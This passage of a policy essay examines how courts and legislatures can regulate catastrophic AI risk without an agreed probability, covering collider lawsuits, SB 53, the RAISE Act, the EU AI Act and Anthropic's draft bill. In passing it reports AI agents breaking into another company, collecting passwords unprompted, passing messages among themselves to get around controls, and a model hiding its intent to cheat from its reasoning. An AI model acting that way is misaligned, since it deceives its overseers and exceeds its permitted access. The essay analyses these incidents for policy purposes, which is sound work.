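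A claimant doesn't have to give a probability, but must give a coherent account of the danger. General distrust of physics isn't enough, and the claimant has to answer the evidence against the claim at a reasonable technical level. The woman's argument depended partly on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. A claimant also can't invent a chain of events for the occasion that nobody could check independently. The size of the feared harm doesn't make up for a missing explanation, even if the harm is the destruction of the Earth.

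The judges wrote that without such minimum standards, the authorities could not tell relevant warnings from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies". Their language resembles the charge that AI risk is a quasi-religious belief, but they reached their conclusion by examining the woman's argument, without asking whether she belonged to a movement or what else she believed.

They also explained why earlier nuclear power cases were different. Everyone in those cases agreed that radioactivity can kill, but they disputed whether engineers could contain it. In the collider case, the government denied that there was any hazard to contain.

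An American lawsuit over the collider also failed. Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, reports that the judge found no "credible threat of harm", and that the US government was the wrong party to sue because it doesn't control the collider.

### Judging the people who say it is safe

The lawyer Eric Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, argued that judges should not avoid cases about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, even though their usual methods fail. An American judge deciding whether to halt an experiment temporarily compares the hardship on each side and asks whether the claim raises "serious questions". The loss of the Earth outweighs any delay to an experiment, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge can't follow the physics well enough to know. Judges also screen expert witnesses partly by asking whether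 their theories are testable, but the only way to confirm the theory that the collider is deadly would be to destroy the Earth.

Cost-benefit analysis does no better. Judge Richard Posner had tried it on the older collider at Brookhaven, with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe over ten years:

$2.1 billion in benefits − $1.7 billion in costs − (0.000001 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion

Posner admitted to having plucked the benefits "out of the air". Johnson therefore raised them to $3 billion and lowered the value of each life from $50,000 to $35,000, and the loss became a gain of $1.1 billion. (Johnson seems to have forgotten that Posner doubled the total to allow for future generations. With the doubling, the gain is about $0.95 billion, so the point survives.)

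Johnson recommends that judges examine the people and the process behind a safety assurance instead. They would ask whether the underlying theory is new or changing, how likely the work is to contain mistakes, whether group loyalty might have silenced doubts, and whether the assessors have a stake in the answer. The collider's safety assurances do badly on these questions. In 1999 physicists argued that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole, but two years later theorists found that the collider might. The next argument was that any black holes would evaporate, until a leading theorist questioned that too. By 2008 the case for safety relied partly on eight white dwarf stars, and the observations of five of them came from one paper. Everyone who wrote the main papers on black holes had ties to CERN.

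Under one set of assumptions, the upper limit on the risk of destroying the Earth was one in 5,000, which the Brookhaven physicists originally called "a comfortable margin of error". They revised their paper after Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, objected.

A judge can use these questions to find weaknesses in a reassurance, but not to establish that a hazard exists. Nearly all research at the edge of knowledge depends on new theory, so a judge who relied on these questions alone could stop most of it. The German requirement of a coherent danger would prevent that. Johnson thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether to stop the collider, but named AI as a subject on which courts might someday face the same problem.

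### The biologists who stopped first

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines DNA from different organisms. Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg and his colleagues acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated.

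The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They ranked experiments by how dangerous they guessed each would be and set precautions to match. For riskier work they wanted sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and they thought a few experiments should not go ahead. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines for the researchers it funded. Congress considered several bills but passed none.

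Scientists then tested the danger. In one set of experiments, they put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the DNA far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special containment. A reduced version of the guidelines still applies. The rules did not severely hold back the field, since American regulators approved insulin from genetically altered bacteria in 1982.

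James Watson came to regret signing the letter, and the precautions probably prevented nothing. But they were a reasonable response to what biologists knew in 1975, and the NIH loosened them as the evidence came in. This approach would be harder to repeat with AI. A few publicly funded laboratories did most of the early DNA work, and they could run the important tests safely in sealed rooms. AI developers compete for enormous sums and have no equally safe way to test the risk of an AI takeover. When an open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, no leading developer announced one.

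### What a legislature may do without proof

OSHA had to justify its rule under a law that Congress had already passed, but Congress has much more freedom when it writes a law. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation" without evidence. A law that restricts speech must pass a stricter test, and developers might argue that publishing an AI model is speech.

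Congress used this freedom in 1958, when it banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the law allowed no exception, even for pesticide residues that posed a trivial risk. Four years later Congress replaced the ban, for pesticides, with a requirement of "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm. This history shows that legislators can act without a probability. It also gives some support to the claim that they shouldn't, because a law that ignores the size of a risk can force regulators to spend their time on trivial ones.

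Congress can also decide who bears the burden of proof. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes required companies to prove that a substance was safe, but had not done so in the workplace safety law. OSHA lost because it tried to shift the burden to companies on its own authority.

European and German judges also give politicians considerable discretion. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that basic decisions about whether to permit risky research belong to the legislature and the government, as long as they respect the freedom of research. It is harder to win a case demanding more protection than politicians have chosen. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that EU judges have applied quantitative thresholds to complaints that a regulator's decision protects people too little. The lack of an agreed probability is therefore a bigger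 problem for a campaigner who asks a court to halt AI development than for a legislature that votes to restrict it.

### Applying the standards to AI

If Congress gave an agency the same power over advanced AI that OSHA has over workplaces, the agency could try to regulate how developers test AI agents. It could cite the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, GPT-6.2 Astra's success against a hardened network, and OpenAI's later tests, in which ordinary protections made such attacks much rarer. This would probably satisfy the benzene standard, because it is evidence that the risk is significant and that a change in practice would reduce it. It would easily meet the *Pfizer* standard. In the German judges' terms, it also makes AI hacking more like radioactivity than like black holes, since nobody denies that the hazard exists.

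A rule based on the risk of extinction would have more trouble under the benzene standard. The agency would have to show that the risk is probably large enough to be significant, though not that extinction is likely. The median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is fifty times Stevens's one in a thousand, but it summarises personal judgements, and a court could reasonably ask what data those judgements are based on. If the agency presumed that every advanced model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, it would repeat OSHA's mistake, unless Congress had written that presumption into the law.

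The *Pfizer* standard is easier to meet. OpenAI's agents collected passwords without being told to, and a model under training learned to keep its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning. Like the rat experiment, these results support some steps in a longer causal chain. No experiment yet supports the last step, in which a system defeats every attempt to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report* could serve as part of the risk assessment, although its experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. A scenario such as *AI 2027*, or one person's p(doom), would be conjecture if it were the only evidence.

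EU judges also ask whether a measure is proportionate. Farmers could raise pigs without virginiamycin, but a halt to AI development would take away benefits that people may have no other way to get. Evidence that would justify compulsory testing might therefore not justify a halt.

A German who sued over AI takeover would start from a better position than the woman in Zurich. Most physicists who had studied her scenario thought it impossible. By contrast, in a 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. A government would find it hard to maintain that science has practically excluded the danger. The claimant could describe a mechanism, cite published experiments and answer Pinker's objections. But an argument that a superintelligence will find some method nobody can imagine,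 and that its good behaviour until then proves nothing, would fail because nobody could check it. Even a coherent claim might fail, because judges leave the weighing of evidence to a government that has examined it responsibly, and because Germany, which has a seat on CERN's council, has none on OpenAI's board.

The answers to Johnson's questions would count against the developers' safety assurances. The science changes within months, many employees own shares, and OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine only one week of its July incident. A judge could put more weight on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell AI models. To learn about the warning signs that OpenAI missed in May, a court would still have to order the company to hand over its records.

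## What laws on catastrophic AI risk require

A duty to report incidents gives a government some of these records without a lawsuit. Laws on catastrophic AI risk in California, New York and the European Union all impose this duty, although their legislators never agreed on how likely a catastrophe is. The legislators defined the harm they feared and required developers to look for ways their models could cause it. The table compares these laws with SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

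| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm threshold** | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident | As in SB 53 | "Systemic risk", with no figure |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | As in SB 53 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those above 10²⁵ operations |
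| **Time to report an incident** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Status in December 2026** | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

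### Why Newsom vetoed the first bill

SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Most of these duties don't depend on a probability, but the ban does, because judging whether a risk is unreasonable requires some idea of how likely the harm is. The developer would have had to make this judgment first, and a court might have made it again later.

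In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and he did not argue that the state should wait for proof. He objected that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about where their abilities were heading. That is a milder demand than asking for the probability of a disaster.

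He also objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his warning that this could create a "false sense of security", because a smaller, specialised system might be used somewhere more dangerous. The objection is fair. Computing power is easy to check before anyone has tested a model, but it is a crude guide to the hazard, and it gets cruder as developers learn to get more from the same computing power. But the law Newsom signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the objection can't have been decisive.

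Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said in a statement from his office that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill, and he rejected the suggestion that it had no basis in evidence. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Mowshowitz wrote that most of the safeguards amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. This describes the paperwork well, but the bill's ban on unreasonable risk required more.

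### What California passed instead

After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn that advice into law, and calls it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. SB 53 does not include the earlier bill's ban on unreasonable risk. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

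Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to harm above the threshold by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The threshold of 50 people is about 16 million times lower than the one in Grey and Segerie's textbook. The California law therefore covers events far smaller than those that concern most people who write about extinction.

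Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for large developers. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state summaries of their risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents. The summaries cover risks from developers' internal use of their models, which matters because the trouble at OpenAI in July 2026 began inside that company. Developers do not have to quantify the risk and can choose their own thresholds, but the law penalises them for ignoring their published frameworks or making false statements about the danger.

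It is less clear that SB 53 would have forced OpenAI to report the July incident. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death or injury, and nobody was hurt. One other kind might apply, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that leave messages for one another are deceiving their developer. The 15-day reporting deadline also starts when an incident is discovered, which in OpenAI's case was weeks after the first signs.

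Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its Attorney General's suspicions to find out whether companies comply. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and trivial for the largest developers, so SB 53 depends mostly on companies not wanting to be caught lying.

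### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it forbade releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments became law in March 2026. They cut the fines by nine-tenths and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also removed the ban on release, as California had. The final version also omits outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

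According to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York kept two provisions that California lacks: a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and a new office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. The office may matter more than the deadline because it can respond to what the reports contain without waiting for another legislative vote.

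The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an estimate of probability, because it defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A *systemic risk* is one that arises from the most capable models, can spread widely and has a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on things such as health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents and test the models, including by attacking them as an adversary would.

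In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must estimate the probability and severity of each, though they may do so in words rather than numbers. They also define tiers of risk, based largely on what a model can do, and decide in advance which tier is unacceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

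A developer can meet the EU's demand for a probability by writing "moderate". This keeps the law workable where no good figure exists, but has the drawback Hickman saw in vague words. The tiers are more useful because they describe hazards, which testers can check.

Unlike California's law, the AI Act largely exempts research on models before companies put them on the EU market, so it probably didn't cover the main model in OpenAI's July incident.

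### A shutdown by letter

The strongest action any government took against an AI model in 2026 used export controls rather than any of these laws. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced families of models, Mythos and Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. The company, which had released Fable 5 to the public that same week, switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers.

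Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that, by Anthropic's account, officials acted because they were worried about a way to get around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. The government did not publish the letter. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

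The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. He cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is when a product reaches someone who should not have it. Lutnick didn't say in his statement how large those risks had been in June or what had reduced them.

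This was the first known use of export controls on access to an AI model, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports doubts about whether the law allows it. The American government stopped two leading models within hours, without giving the public a probability or even a reason. People who fear AI catastrophe could welcome the speed, but nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had prevented a serious danger or overreacted to a minor one. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

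### The White House Accord

The administration's next step was much gentler. On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

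The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists those the companies have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company will form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

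The accord sets no harm threshold, no penalty and no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet every deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor had no work to do until spring. Still, the accord calls for outside audits, which neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act requires, and it includes Meta, which rejected the EU's code. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. If it does, legislators will have to decide what the auditors should look for, which the accord leaves to the companies.

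### Proving an imminent catastrophe

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would replace orders like the one in June with a court hearing. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and *imminent* risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

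The figures are the same as in SB 53, but they have a different purpose. In California, a developer must assess and write about risks of this size, and if it assesses them badly, the result is a poor document. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to prove to a federal judge that such a risk exists and is about to materialise. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the clauses that make this hard. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of *not* blocking it.

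The objection that nobody can put a number on the risk applies again when a law requires a hazard to be "imminent". Testers can show a judge that a model is a hazard, for instance because it can break into hardened networks. Showing that the hazard is imminent also requires saying how likely the harm is and how soon it will happen, which testers have no way to measure. They would need to know who will get hold of the model, what those people want and how well their targets can defend themselves.

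The cost of a block makes the difficulty worse. Suppose that blocking a model would cost its developer and users $200 million. If the danger is a cyberattack that would do $1 billion of damage, the block is worth its cost only if it removes at least a one-in-five chance of the attack. If the danger is an epidemic that would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life, removing a one-in-50,000 chance is enough. But few judges would call an epidemic imminent if its chance were one in 50,000. The draft could therefore prevent a block in the case where cost-benefit analysis supports it most.

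Proving an imminent loss of control would be harder still. Even Christiano, who fears a takeover within a few years, gives his view as a rough personal judgement, and the developer's lawyers could easily find experts who disagree. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies disclosed in the summer seems to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. The department would have to extrapolate from small harms to a large one, and the incidents of 2026 don't support that.

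*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who defended the company's draft bill while promising changes. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse, which is hard to dispute after June. He also accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and compared the proposal to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers.

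Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He adds that even under the workplace safety law, a judge can order an employer to stop before hearing the employer's side. He likewise wants the government to block an AI model first and both sides to argue about it afterwards.

A ten-day order deals with the lack of a probability estimate better than either the June letter or the draft. It does far less harm than an indefinite order, so a judge can reasonably grant it on weaker evidence, and the government would have to explain itself within two weeks. It would also give the government time to get evidence about the model, most of which is inside the company. Under the draft, the company would choose and pay the evaluator. But officials could use repeated short orders, or the threat of them, to bully a company they disliked.

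The main rival to Anthropic's draft in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would set standards for evaluators and let the government stop the release of risky models. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects they would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Both bills would override some state laws on frontier models, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic has called its own wording on this point "not precise enough" and said it will rewrite it.

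### Which tools need a probability

In general, the more a law would burden people if the danger turned out to be imaginary, the better the estimate of the risk it needs. A disclosure law requires a large developer to spend some staff time and perhaps reveal a few commercial secrets. The public will have lost almost nothing if AI proves harmless, so legislators need only believe that the danger is worth knowing about.

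Incident reporting needs even less agreement, because it concerns past events. A better law would also make companies report how many tasks their agents completed, a figure missing from METR's list of incidents and needed to calculate how often incidents occur.

An auditor needs a standard, but the standard can be a list of practices. An auditor can check whether a company tested its model for hacking ability, or whether an engineer had the authority to stop a training run, without holding any view on extinction. The bigger worry is that auditors may not be independent of the companies they audit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them.

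A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, and an inspector looks for holes in the explanation. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out four arguments that an AI developer could make:

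1. The model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
2. It is capable, but the measures around it would stop it.
3. It could get past those measures, but wouldn't try.
4. Other AI systems, which have earned people's trust, judge it to be safe.

The first argument is the easiest to check, and developers could rely on it until recently, but they are losing it for hacking. After GPT-6.2 Astra's results in the British test, OpenAI could hardly argue that the model is incapable of a serious cyberattack. It has to argue that its safeguards would stop one, which testers can check by attacking the safeguards. The third argument depends on a model's goals, which nobody can reliably inspect.

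Deciding that a system is "safe enough" still involves a judgement about probability, but the developer can divide that judgement into smaller, testable claims, such as that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to get help with a pathogen gets past the safeguards. But people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fault, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

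A licensing law also needs a standard for refusing applicants. American aviation rules require that a failure which would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean no more than once in a billion flying hours. They can support that figure with records of how often parts fail. An AI regulator has no such records, but could instead set limits on abilities that testers can measure, such as refusing a licence to any model that gives a novice working instructions for making a pathogen. Someone would still have to decide whether avoiding the danger is worth losing the model's benefits, and that decision depends partly on the size of the risk.

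A ban or a general pause needs the strongest evidence, because it would do the most harm if the danger is imaginary. A pause that applies only to a model that has failed a specific test is easier to justify, because others can examine the failure. Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence is among the hardest to justify, and his case for it depends on a probability of catastrophe that his critics say nobody knows.

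### Whether the state may act on contested beliefs

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to strong restrictions on grounds of political principle. One can set out their argument like this:

1. A liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. Reasonable people can reject every estimate of existential risk from AI, because none has a sound basis.
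3. Therefore the state should not use those estimates to restrict people's freedom.

This works whether or not fear of AI is religious, unlike May's proposal to treat people who have that fear as a religious community, because a secular hunch is no better a reason than a revelation for restricting someone else's freedom.

The conclusion still allows a law based on other reasons, though there were few when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in July 2024. A legislator can now cite the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody disputes that it happened.

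The first step is also too strong if it lets any reasonable critic block a law. Economists disagree about how a minimum wage affects employment, and legislatures set one anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have heavier burdens in mind, and their example is a restriction on downloadable models. The principle is plausible if it covers only burdens like that, but then it hardly applies to SB 53, which requires a few very rich companies to publish documents.

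Defenders of precaution can use the same principle to argue that the belief that it is safe to keep building more capable AI is also controversial, and that the people who would die if it is false have not agreed to take the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but liberal states have never recognized a freedom to endanger other people. A factory owner, for example, can't put an untested chemical into a river above a town and leave the residents to prove that it is poisonous.

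That comparison only partly helps the defenders. The town has a good complaint because chemicals in rivers have poisoned people before, so the residents can describe the hazard and how it would reach them. The comparison holds for AI's use in hacking and biological weapons, but nothing comparable to an AI takeover has ever happened. The complaint about AI is still strong enough to justify making developers test their models and show the results. Whether it justifies stopping them depends on how bad and how likely one thinks the outcome is, which the two sides still dispute.

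### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They want governments to aim for *resilience*, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong and to recover from it.

They mainly criticize *nonproliferation*, the policy of keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few approved developers. They think it is hard to enforce, because knowledge of how to build models spreads and the cost keeps falling. It is also brittle, because if a country's safety depends on criminals not having a certain model, one leak removes the protection. By contrast, a hospital that has repaired its software is safer whichever model attackers use. Restrictions would also concentrate power in a few companies.

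Resilience measures can help protect against misuse. Someone using a model to help make a virus will probably need to order pieces of DNA, and sellers can check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. The check works even if the model came from another country or a free download, which no American licence would cover. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

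*AI as Normal Technology* supports measures including transparency rules for developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early-warning systems. California's SB 53 contains most of these. Two of the best-known critics of p(doom) therefore support much of a law enacted because of catastrophic risk, without accepting any estimate of that risk.

The objection to relying on resilience is that it works only if the means of recovery survive. A city with good fire engines can recover from many fires and learn from each one, but not from a disaster that destroys the engines too. This is Mowshowitz's point about mistakes that can't be undone. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many defences have to fail before a catastrophe happens, so strengthening each one makes the worst outcome less likely. That is a good answer if the defences fail independently, but a capable system could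 work against all of them at once.

The July incident also weakens the argument that slow adoption gives everyone time to prepare. Hospitals and banks may well take years to adopt a new model, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company before anyone outside OpenAI had adopted the main model. When a danger begins inside a developer, the time available depends on how fast the developer works, and the rest of the economy has to be resilient beforehand.

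The two approaches compete less than their supporters suggest. Checking DNA orders does not make it harder to inspect an AI company, and a tested way of shutting down a model is a form of resilience. They do conflict over whether the public should be allowed to download the most capable models. Open release helps defenders and spreads power, but no one can recall a model after people have copied it.

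### Whether such laws distract from present harms

Lennard complained that the executives' warnings distract from harms AI already causes. Gebru and others made the same complaint about the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. The corresponding objection to legislation is that politicians have limited time and that a law on catastrophic risk lets them and the companies claim to have dealt with AI.

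The thresholds give the objection some force. If a chatbot encouraged 60 unhappy teenagers to harm themselves in separate conversations, this would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a *single* incident and lists only a few causes. A biased hiring program would fall far short of this definition. Newsom made a related point in his veto message for SB 1047, criticising the bill for ignoring whether a system makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data.

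Evidence that attention to catastrophic risk displaces other concerns is weak. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI wiping out humanity became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and they remained more concerned about these present harms than about extinction. The experiments measured public opinion just after people read a headline, so they are only indirect evidence of how legislative committees divide their time.

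Legislatures have regulated both catastrophic risk and everyday uses of AI. In the year it passed the RAISE Act, New York also enacted rules for chatbots and for the disclosure of synthetic media, MultiState reports. The EU's AI Act covers both systemic risk and everyday uses, such as software that sorts job applications. Attention to catastrophic risk may still have displaced other rules, since nobody knows what these legislators would have passed without it.

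One kind of protection could displace another more directly through federal law, since a weak national law that overrides the states would prevent them from passing stronger ones. So far, the bills before Congress and Anthropic's draft would mainly override state rules about frontier models. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft leaves state laws on child safety and civil rights alone. If it passed as written, it would displace state laws on catastrophic risk.
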